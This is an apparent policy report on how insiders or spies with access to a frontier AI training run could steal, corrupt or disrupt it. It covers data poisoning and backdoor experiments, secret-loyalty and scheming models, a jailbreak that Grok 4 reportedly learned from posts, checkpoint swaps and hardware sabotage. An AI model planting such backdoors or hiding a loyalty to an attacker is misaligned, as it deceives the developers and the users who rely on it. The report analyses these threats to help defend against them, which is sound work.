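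A limit of this kind does little to stop a spy from following the run. RAND thought it would leave researchers room to work because nobody can read more than about 100 bits of text per second. But a spy doesn't need to read faster than a researcher, so any limit that lets an engineer follow the run from her desk also lets someone using her account follow it. Over a 90-day run, a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour would allow 864 megabytes out, enough to send the whole training log more than fifty times.

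The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about these limits more than about most measures. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would hardly disturb normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A developer sometimes has to move the whole model, for instance to the servers that will answer customers, and no limit can apply to that transfer. RAND proposed requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy.

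When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. It said the limits were meant to make a theft take long enough for the company to notice. It described them as preliminary and didn't give a figure, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The security standard Anthropic was applying also didn't cover attacks by states that target the company specifically, for example with newly developed methods, and those states are the most likely to spy on its training runs.

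A training cluster should be easier to restrict than the servers that answer millions of customers, because it doesn't have to send data to the public. But its engineers still need to send logs to their screens and checkpoints to the machines where they test them. Each checkpoint that leaves the cluster is another copy to protect, and it may end up somewhere with weaker security.

### What an unfinished checkpoint is worth

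A checkpoint stolen midway through a run is a usable model, and it also spares the thief much of the computation, which is the most expensive part of training. The 500-billion-weight model in the earlier example would need about 1.5 × 10^26 operations over the whole run, so stealing a checkpoint at the halfway point would save the thief about 7.5 × 10^25 operations. A state with few advanced chips would gain the most.

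Because the loss falls more and more slowly, a half-trained model can be close to the finished one by that measure. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for this in 2022, which they fitted to their own experiments:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. With 500 billion weights, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 after 5 trillion tokens, 1.81 after 25 trillion and 1.79 after 50 trillion. The second half of the run reduces the loss by only about 0.01.

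That makes the checkpoint look better than it is. The formula came from much smaller models, and it describes runs that engineers planned to end after that number of tokens. Midway through a longer run, the learning rate is usually still high, and the loss often drops noticeably once engineers lower the rate. A small difference in loss can also matter a lot in hard tasks such as finding security flaws.

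The checkpoint will also lack the later stage of training, which turns a predictor of text into something that follows instructions and works through problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the techniques used in this stage as typically cheap compared with the main run, so a rival with its own methods could supply much of what is missing. But developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago, so a checkpoint from before that stage lacks more of the final model's ability than it once would have.

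A thief who wanted to continue the run would need a larger file. Training software commonly keeps two running averages for each weight, along with a more precise copy of the weight. At 12 bytes per weight, the full training state of a trillion-weight model is 12 terabytes, which would take 11 days to transfer at 100 megabits per second. The thief would also need a large cluster, and either the developer's code and data or good substitutes.

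Even a thief who can do none of this learns something from the weights. RAND points out that their structure may reveal the model's design, which many developers keep secret.

Each new checkpoint is normally better than the last, so a thief who expects to keep access has a reason to wait for the end of the run. A thief who expects to be found soon would do better to copy the latest checkpoint right away. But starting early helps less if copying is slow. At 1 megabit per second, a thief who began copying the full trillion-weight model on day 30 of a 90-day run would receive the last of the file on day 215, more than four months after the run had finished.

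## How does the same access allow corruption of the model?

Corrupting a model may require adding only a few megabytes, whereas stealing one means getting terabytes out of a cluster unnoticed. In the best-known experiments, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in language models with 250 documents, or roughly 2 megabytes of text. A harmful change to the training code could be even smaller. Unlike theft, corruption usually requires the ability to change something inside the developer's systems.

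### A weaker model or a disloyal one

Banerjee and Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, call corruption "model sabotage" if it makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and "model subversion" if it makes the model serve the attacker.

A subverted model might simply have a political bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party. It might instead have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a phrase in the user's request. In the most serious case, it would have a secret loyalty and would scheme for the attacker all the time. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models didn't yet have the awareness or independence to do this, but thought they might soon.

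Ordinary tests can reveal a weakened model, but a backdoored one does well on every test that doesn't include the trigger. A tester is unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. If the trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters, there are 26^10, or about 140 trillion, possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than four years.

But a developer can miss model sabotage too. In an earlier essay, Banerjee pointed out that an attack might hurt a model's performance in real use without lowering its test scores, and that a developer who does see lower scores may struggle to find the cause. The developer also has no untampered copy of a frontier run to compare against, only a forecast from smaller models. According to the loss formula in the previous section, the second half of a run lowers the loss by only about 0.01. Tampering that raised the loss by that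 much would cancel months of computation, and the engineers might well blame a poor data mixture.

A state that wanted to slow a rival down would choose sabotage. Subversion would make more sense if the state expected the rival's army or software industry to depend on the model. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to bother with sabotage yet, because AI was not essential to weapons development and the United States and China were not in an urgent race, but they expected this to change.

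### Poisoning the training data

An outsider can try to corrupt a model without breaking into anything, because much of the training text comes from public websites. Planting chosen examples in the training data is called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne compare the outsider's version to "spray and pray", because the attacker can't tell whether the developer will collect the planted text, whether its filters will remove it, or what effect it will have.

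Banerjee and Aarne say this has already happened. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which gave users a way around the safety limits of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Banerjee's essay describes a similar case that was accidental. Pliny had posted so many jailbreak prompts on the social network X that Grok 4, a model trained on X posts, dropped its safeguards when a user typed Pliny's name in a certain form. Banerjee added that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories, so the R1 case may be less certain than he and Aarne later made it sound.

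A spy inside the developer's network would have much better odds, because anyone who has followed a training run closely will have seen where the data comes from and how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 who steal the logins of several engineers at an American AI company. The officers study the data filters, write code that will get past them, and post it in public repositories, where the company collects it for its next model. The finished model then writes software with security flaws for American users.

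The officers in this scenario never change a file inside the company. They only need to read files, so a read-only account is more dangerous than it first appears. However, developers usually collect most of their text before a run begins, so a spy would have a better chance of poisoning the next model than the one in training. Banerjee also doubts that this backdoor would stay hidden, because a trigger as common as American software would probably go off during testing. A rarer trigger would be safer for the attacker but would affect fewer users.

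A spy who can change files could add documents directly to the stored data. The data used for training after the main run is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne think such an attack would be more likely to succeed, partly because they suspect developers check this data less carefully than text from the web.

A poisoned document would probably leave no visible trace in the training log. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 trillion tokens in 600,000 steps, or about 83 million tokens per step. A single poisoned document of 1,680 tokens makes up one part in 50,000 of its batch. Even if the loss on those tokens were 10 higher than usual, the batch average would rise by only 0.0002. The storage system would provide better evidence, because it normally records when a file changed and which account changed it. The document also remains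 in the data, but investigators can find it only if they know what to look for and the developer kept the exact data used in training.

### The experiments with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, across all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on either half or twice as many. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens. They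 wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

They measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss).

A perplexity of 50 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the backdoor to work.

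Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-weight model, which read 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained only 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of that model's data. They made up a much larger share of the smallest model's data, 0.0035 per cent, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both models. By comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who edited Wikipedia could poison about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset.

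The researchers also tested poisoning that starts late in training, which is closer to the situation of a spy who breaks in partway through a run. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The backdoor slowly faded when the researchers continued training on clean text.

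In another test, they gave Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they used a hundred times as many clean ones. The model still did well on ordinary tests and mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed it would usually get no hint.

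It's uncertain how much of this applies to a frontier model. A run of 50 trillion tokens uses about 190 times as much text as the largest run in the experiments. If 250 documents were still enough, only one token in about 120 million would be poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne take the results to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights.

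Producing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during training. A model that inserts subtle security flaws into code, but only for certain customers, would have to learn much more, and they say they don't know whether that takes more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during the main run survives the later stage of training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but they had planted those backdoors after the main run.

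Filters also make the outsider's task harder. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 250,000 of them for 250 to get through. At 1,680 tokens each, that is 420 million tokens, which would still be less than 0.001 per cent of a 50-trillion-token dataset. Placing that much text where the developer will collect it is a sizeable job, which an intruder can avoid by adding documents after the filters have run.

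### Poisoned data that looks harmless

The documents in these experiments contained nonsense that a person reading them would have noticed. Researchers have since made poisoned data that is much harder to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked and which behaviour it would produce.

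In another experiment, researchers trained a model on material that matched the good robot from the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the aims of that film's murderous robot. Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the data, and the model inferred both from its earlier training. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either of these attacks in the data.

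Anthropic researchers have also shown that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. This works only when both models derive from the same original model, which normally protects a developer from outsiders, but not from a spy who has copied a checkpoint. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, raises the possibility that an attacker with access to a half-trained model could use it to create poisoned data that looks harmless. Stealing a model could help someone corrupt it in this way, though nobody seems to have shown that this works on a frontier run.

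### Changing the code or the settings

A spy who reads the training code to learn a developer's methods would need the same knowledge to tamper with the code. The code and settings determine which data the model is trained on, how far each step moves the weights and what the log records. A small change could make the run less efficient, damage the model or inflate the measurements.

To alter the training code, a spy needs an account that can edit it or control of a machine that runs it. Many engineers on a training team have one or the other. Developers keep their own code in a system that records each change with its author and date. That record doesn't cover every copy on every machine, and training also relies on software written by other organisations. Someone who alters one of those copies leaves no trace in the company's own history of changes. Engineers could find the alteration by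 comparing the file on the affected machine with the official version, if they thought to do so.

Code tampering usually produces symptoms such as crashes, jumps in the loss or a model that doesn't learn, but engineers see these every week for innocent reasons. Banerjee and Aarne left this kind of attack out of their report but considered it plausible, particularly during an arms race between the United States and China.

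### Altering a stored checkpoint

An intruder with write access to storage could also change the weights directly in a checkpoint that engineers will later use to resume the run. A spy who has already copied checkpoints knows where they are, how often the software saves them and which one the engineers tested last.

Crude changes to weights are relatively easy to find. Banerjee and Aarne explain that setting some weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and that adding random noise makes the loss jump above its value at the last checkpoint. Developers normally have earlier checkpoints and their losses to compare against, but Banerjee said in his essay that he wouldn't be surprised if companies were moving so fast that they skipped the comparison.

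Both authors worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version separately and replaces the real one with it. The attacker would need a copy of the model, enough chips to retrain it and a way to get the poisoned version back in. At 100 megabits per second, sending in a 2-terabyte model takes 44 hours, the same as sending one out. If the run is still going, the engineers will have produced newer checkpoints by then, and they would lose a noticeable amount of progress by resuming from the attacker's version. The finished model is an easier target because it no longer changes, but that also makes it easier for the developer to check.

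### The intern at ByteDance

In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with his colleagues' training runs. He already had access to the team's systems and was not a spy. ByteDance, the intern and several former colleagues have since given very different accounts of how much he did.

In October 2024, after the story had spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training tasks (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It called rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and said the incident had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. The $10 million figure in some headlines came from the social media posts.

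In an internal notice the next month, ByteDance wrote that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared out resources, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024). ByteDance sued him because he repeatedly denied wrongdoing, an unnamed insider told a Chinese newspaper cited in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* (Chen). The company asked for 8 million yuan in damages, another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters report in The Star, described the target as the infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that its large models were unaffected.

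A Beijing court ordered the intern, Tian Keyu, to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending on 13 October 2026. iFeng also reports that the court took away Tian's intern pay. Tian said the 500,000 yuan equalled that pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the pay is part of the 500,000 yuan or owed on top of it.

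Tian, who now runs an AI start-up, gave his version in a podcast released on 12 October 2026. Former colleagues responded with a long document, which three of them signed by name. iFeng checked their online profiles and found that two were joint first authors of the paper on one of the affected projects. This supports their claim that they were there, but it does not support everything they allege.

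| | ByteDance's notice | Tian Keyu | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | June and July 2024 | About five times in ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What did he do? | Tampered with code to disrupt a research project | Stopped or froze one colleague's jobs | Damaged an image project, then a larger video project |
| Why? | Unhappiness over resources | Anger at a colleague who was stopping other people's jobs | They note that the target shifted to the project receiving more chips |

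Huxiu's *双面田柯宇：一次无法自圆其说的“行侠仗义”* (2026) gives the colleagues' account. Training of the video model broke down every two or three days at first, and later every two or three hours. One machine in a hundred would go wrong, then pass every test when engineers isolated it. The team had to throw away checkpoints from weeks of work. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock and suspected the network, the hardware or the underlying software. The colleagues also say that some of the tampering kept the monitors looking normal while the model got worse.

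On 30 July an engineer examining a faulty machine found that someone had altered a standard piece of training software on it. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it, and the next day the team found suspicious code in his personal folder. Tian and ByteDance had not responded to the new details when the articles appeared. In the podcast, Tian denied poisoning anything. He said he had never claimed to be blameless, only that he was not the villain of the rumours, according to DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”：以暴制暴* (2026).

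If the colleagues are right, experienced engineers spent more than two months mistaking one intern's tampering for hardware trouble. The colleagues also allege that he attended the debugging meetings and was in the group chat, so he knew what the team would check next. A foreign spy who could read staff messages would have the same advantage. The login records pointed to Tian because he had used his own account, whereas an intruder with a stolen login would have left an innocent engineer's name. The case is weaker evidence about subversion, since nobody claims that Tian tried to hide a behaviour in a model.

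Even crude damage can go unnoticed for hours. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing who used an old password to log in to a cluster his department had been told to leave. He ran a command to delete another department's files, including training material and models, and went home. Staff noticed 17 hours later, after the command had deleted 89 terabytes. Prosecutors said he wanted space to run an acquaintance's model. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

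### What a developer can check

Developers can detect many changes to stored data with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If anyone alters even one character, the fingerprint no longer matches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check regularly and keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite. They also want developers to record where and when they collected each text, and which model wrote any artificial examples. These measures protect the data from the moment the developer records it, but they don't show that a web page was clean before then.

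A reliable record of the data would also help after training. Banerjee suggests running all of it through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If the trigger is in the data, it will set off that behaviour. Processing text takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training, so the check would need around a third of the original run's computation. It would not detect a trigger that never appears in the data.

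The usual proposal for protecting checkpoints is to sign them. The system that saves a checkpoint calculates its hash and adds a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Engineers who check the signature before resuming the run or releasing the model would then detect a swapped file. But a signature only shows that the file hasn't changed since the system saved it. If someone had already corrupted the training data or code, the system would sign a corrupted model.

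A signature also cannot show that each change between two checkpoints was legitimate, because training is supposed to change the weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving a full record of every step, but expect it to exceed the available storage. For a trillion-weight model with 12 terabytes of training state, saving that state at each of 600,000 steps would take 7.2 million terabytes.

Repeating only parts of the run takes less computation. An auditor starts from one signed checkpoint, reruns the training with the recorded data and code, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 segments, an intruder has tampered with 10 of them, and the auditor repeats 50 at random. The auditor has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one bad segment, using 5 per cent of the original computation.

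An auditor who repeats a training run to check for tampering may not get exactly the same result, even if nobody interfered. Thousands of chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Accidental hardware errors make that decision harder. Banerjee and Aarne describe fully repeatable training as a subject for further research. Even an exact repeat would not reveal poisoned documents in the recorded data, because the second run would learn the same backdoor.

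That leaves checks on the model itself. Testers can give it many prompts and look for odd behaviour, or researchers can examine its weights and internal calculations. Banerjee and Aarne think that prompts alone are unlikely to find a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Forethought thinks that such tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, though perhaps not in future ones. Banerjee and Aarne say that looking inside a model can often reveal backdoors that ordinary tests miss, but that this is expensive for a large model and attackers may design backdoors to escape it.

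A spy who has followed the run may know exactly which tests the developer uses. Forethought suggests experiments in which one team plants backdoors, knowing how the other team will look for them. If this knowledge helps the attackers a lot, companies may have to keep some details of their tests secret from most of their staff. Forethought would combine such tests with tamper-proof records of the data and protection against model swaps, but suspects that frontier companies currently rely on the tests alone.

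## How does the same access allow disruption of the hardware?

Stopping a training run takes less skill than stealing the model or corrupting it, because many of the tools engineers use to watch a run can also stop it. An intruder with access to those tools can cancel jobs, switch off servers and sometimes damage them.

### Monitoring tools that also control machines

Engineers can use the job scheduler to cancel jobs as well as list them. Some newer systems stop jobs automatically. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks each machine's network links, chips and temperature every few seconds. When a reading clearly points to a broken machine, a central controller stops the job, replaces the machine with a spare and resumes training. Anyone who took over that controller could stop every run it manages. Someone who could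 only falsify the readings might also be able to stop those runs, because the controller acts on the readings automatically.

Even a tool meant only for testing can change how the hardware runs. At ByteDance, an Nvidia diagnostic program accidentally removed a lock that engineers had placed on the chips' clock speed, and the chips then ran more slowly.

An intruder can gain deeper control through the management controller in each server, which reports temperatures and can also restart or reprogram the machine. The controller works outside the operating system, so security programs on the server generally can't detect an intruder there.

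In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the management controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw let an intruder take full control without a password, and Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists its severity as 10 out of 10. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added it to a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record of the flaw, lists 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to deal with it.

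It was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. An intruder could use it to change a server's basic software, trap servers in endless restarts that staff could stop only by going to the machines, or raise the voltage enough to destroy components. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of equipment, so it has a reason to stress the danger. CISA didn't say who had exploited the flaw or against whom, and Eclypsium reports no attack on an AI cluster.

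The building also has control systems, which operators use both to read temperatures and electrical loads and to set pumps, fans and power supplies. A rack of AI chips can draw up to 250 kilowatts, and above 100 kilowatts it needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. If the cooling fails, the chips slow down to prevent damage and eventually shut off. Iran damaged Amazon's Gulf data centres with drones in March 2026 without needing network access, but an attack through cooling or power controls leaves less evidence of who was responsible.

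A saboteur may not need to break in. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that someone could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before the operator installs it.

### Why sabotage can look like an accident

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 per cent of the other 419. Later papers often misreport the total as one hardware failure every 2.8 hours.

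Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give figures for larger Meta clusters.

| Meta cluster | Interruptions | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 chips | 466 in 54 days | 2.8 hours |
| About 32,000 chips | 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers | 2.6 hours, assuming eight chips per server |
| About 100,000 chips | About 80 a day | 18 minutes |

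Other estimates for 100,000 chips are closer to half an hour. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that chips use to communicate, cites a calculation for the network links alone. If each link fails once in five years on average, the expected time to the first failure is

5 years ÷ 100,000 links = 26 minutes.

ByteDance's figures cover every training job on its platform, large and small. Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded more than 38,000 failures that produced a clear error message and about 6,000 that did not. In most of the failures without a clear message, the job stopped making progress.

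Engineers don't find the cause of every failure, because an idle cluster costs more than a few discarded machines. ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines when it can't quickly tell which one is at fault. In 19 large jobs, trying again fixed 23 per cent of the failures. Meta's engineers tested their fault-locating tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 faults, and it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. But knowing which machine stopped doesn't explain why it stopped, and an intruder's command could stop a machine just as a broken part does.

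Some kinds of sabotage would be easier to hide than others. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions on the 32,000-chip cluster. Chip memory caused 155 of them, 38 were system reboots, and only two came from the cooling system. A few extra reboots would attract little notice, but a few extra cooling failures might stand out. Wan and colleagues say that several machines rarely fail at the same moment, so an intruder who switched off hundreds at once could hardly make it look accidental.

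### Chips that return wrong answers

Some faulty chips return a wrong result without reporting an error, so the training software treats the result as correct. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Because the chips combine their calculations at every step, one wrong number can affect the whole model.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million chip-hours. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty chips, and most of the incidents had set off no alarm in the training software. At that rate, a run would have an incident about every eight days on 10,000 chips, or every 19 hours on 100,000.

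These errors are hard to tell from software bugs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes ten runs that ByteDance engineers started from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in some runs, at a different step each time, while nothing went wrong in the others. A defective chip caused the jumps. Engineers who face such errors often spend days or weeks looking for a mistake in the code.

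Hardware tests don't reliably find defective chips. Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance say that standard tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective chips they dealt with, whereas Wan and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that Nvidia's own test catches about 70 per cent. Engineers can also repeat the training until the error returns, but Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a chip that goes wrong once in 10,000 repeats this way would take almost three times the computation of the full training run. They have since built a system that usually finds the chip within an hour or so.

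Seven machines at Meta caused 37 interruptions through silent corruption or invalid numbers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

The training loss doesn't reliably show how much damage hardware errors have done. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart. When they trained finished models further on the faulty machines, the loss sometimes jumped, and in some cases the errors ruined the model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced errors into two small models. The effects of the errors that raised the loss most at first tended to fade, while other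 errors that barely changed the loss did lasting damage.

An intruder might be able to make such errors more common. Ma and colleagues note that some defects appear only at certain temperatures or workloads, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds power fluctuations to the list. Someone who controlled a server's voltage or cooling could therefore make a weak chip fail more often. None of these studies tested this, and the intruder would have little control over which weights changed.

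Silent corruption is probably more useful to a saboteur as cover. Engineers know that chips sometimes miscalculate, so they can blame strange results on the hardware, and the ByteDance intern's former colleagues say he benefited from this. The cover is imperfect because every fault that Lei and colleagues detected kept recurring on the same chip. If the errors continued after engineers replaced the chip, they would have reason to suspect another cause.

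### What a crash costs

An intruder who merely crashes a run does little financial harm. The value of the lost computation is

cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × hours lost.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, an hour on each is worth $2, and the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A crash just before a save loses half an hour of work, or $100,000, and an average crash loses half that. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a run of this size takes up to ten minutes, which adds at most about $33,000. A 90-day run on the same cluster costs $432 million, so even the worst crash wastes only about 0.03 per cent of that sum.

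In practice the loss may be even smaller. A cluster that fails every 18 minutes would lose most of its work if it saved a checkpoint only every 30 minutes, so its engineers have to save more often. ByteDance's software can save one at every step while slowing training by less than 1 per cent, so a failure loses little beyond the time needed to restart. Meta's method lets the rest of the cluster continue while one section restarts, which cuts the pause from ten minutes to three and raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent.

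Many crashes together could stall a run. A run that fails every 18 minutes and needs ten minutes to restart trains for only eight minutes between failures. If an intruder doubled the number of failures, the average gap would shrink to nine minutes, leaving almost no time to train. But that would take 80 extra crashes a day, which the engineers would surely notice.

A slowdown is harder to notice and can do far more damage, since one slow chip delays all the others. Meta's Llama 3 engineers found such chips hard to detect, and *GUARD*, a paper on detecting them, explains that the usual health checks often miss them because those checks mainly test whether a machine works correctly. Slowdowns also happen naturally. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a study in which background programs and network problems slowed training by about 35 per cent on average, and *MCCL* reports a cited finding that slowdowns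 from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Midday heat alone changed the speed of Llama 3's training by 1 to 2 per cent.

Slowing a run by 5 per cent adds almost five days, at $4.8 million a day. The table compares this with a crash and a long closure, counting only the value of the chips' time.

| What happens to the 100,000-chip cluster | Time lost | Computation lost |
|---|---|---|
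| One crash just before a save | 30 minutes, plus the restart | $100,000, plus up to $33,000 |
| A 5 per cent slowdown throughout a 90-day run | Almost 5 days | $23 million |
| A six-month closure after physical damage | 6 months | $880 million |

Gladstone AI claimed that a $20,000 attack could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, according to Perrigo. Outsiders can't test the claim because the firm removed the details from the public version of its report. A closure could last that long because some equipment is hard to replace. Gladstone said that many important parts come mostly or entirely from China and that some have waiting lists of several years. It expected China to delay deliveries if the United States seemed close to building an AI far more capable than people. If that is right, China could prolong the effects of sabotage against an American data centre by shipping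 parts slowly.

### Keeping monitoring apart from control

To disrupt a cluster, an intruder with read-only access also needs an account that can cancel jobs, administrator rights over the management controllers, or permission to change settings in the building's control software. Read access helps the intruder time the disruption, because the logs show when the software last saved a checkpoint.

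Monitoring the hardware doesn't require control over it. Meta's fault-finding tool needs only read access, and it collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds without slowing the training. A developer could show the tool's results to many employees while allowing very few to restart machines.

Eclypsium recommends protecting management controllers by installing fixes promptly, managing passwords carefully and dividing up the network so that an intruder elsewhere can't easily reach the controllers. A separate management network also needs guarding, because a thief could use it to send out a model's weights, as IAPS points out. To protect power and cooling, operators can install devices that cut the power at a fixed temperature or voltage and that no network command can override.

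Waiting for a person to approve every restart would be slow, which gives developers a strong reason to leave monitoring and control joined. If an engineer took ten minutes to approve each restart and the cluster failed 80 times a day, it would spend more than 13 hours a day waiting. A more practical rule would let the software replace a few machines on its own but require two people to approve anything larger, such as restarting hundreds of servers or changing their basic software. ByteDance calculated that four spare machines for every 1,024 would cover ordinary failures 99 per cent of the time, so the rule would seldom slow the engineers down. An intruder could still crash the run by stopping one machine at a time, but would need more than 170 worst-case crashes to waste as much computation as the 5 per cent slowdown.

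## Is access enough for sabotage?

An intruder with an engineer's stolen account can stop a training run with one command, but the engineers can usually restart it within minutes. To do lasting harm, the intruder has to keep the engineers from noticing or undoing the damage, which takes detailed knowledge of the system. The malware fast16, which security researchers first described publicly in 2026, shows how much knowledge that can require. Its designers built it around 2005 to make long physics simulations finish normally but give wrong answers. Someone secretly weakening an AI model would similarly want training to finish normally but produce a worse model.

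### How fast16 changed the results of simulations

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis, *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet*, in April 2026. Time stamps in the files date the main parts of the software to the summer of 2005. Attackers can forge time stamps, but the software also doesn't run on Windows 7 or later, which fits that date.

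Fast16 had two main parts. A carrier program installed it and spread it to other computers. A driver, which ran at the deepest level of Windows, sat between the disk and the programs that users opened. When Windows read a program from the disk, the driver compared its code with 101 rules, each describing a short sequence of machine instructions. If a rule matched, the driver either noted a location in the program's memory or redirected the program to fast16's own code. The driver changed only the copy in memory and left the file on the disk intact.

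SentinelLABS ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The most likely targets were a package for designing buildings, a program that models the movement of water, and LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. SentinelLABS couldn't identify every target or say what the altered calculations were for.

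In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a similar program, AUTODYN, as another. The company concluded that the designers were almost certainly trying to disrupt nuclear weapons research, particularly simulations of explosives compressing uranium.

Simulating an explosion in LS-DYNA requires choosing an equation of state, a formula that relates a material's pressure to its density. The main tampering routine for LS-DYNA took effect only if the user had chosen one of three equations for high explosives. Certain quantities in the simulation also had to reach five times their starting value, so the tampering affected only full-scale runs. The last condition was a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's normal density is about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion, the inward blast that sets off some nuclear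 weapons.

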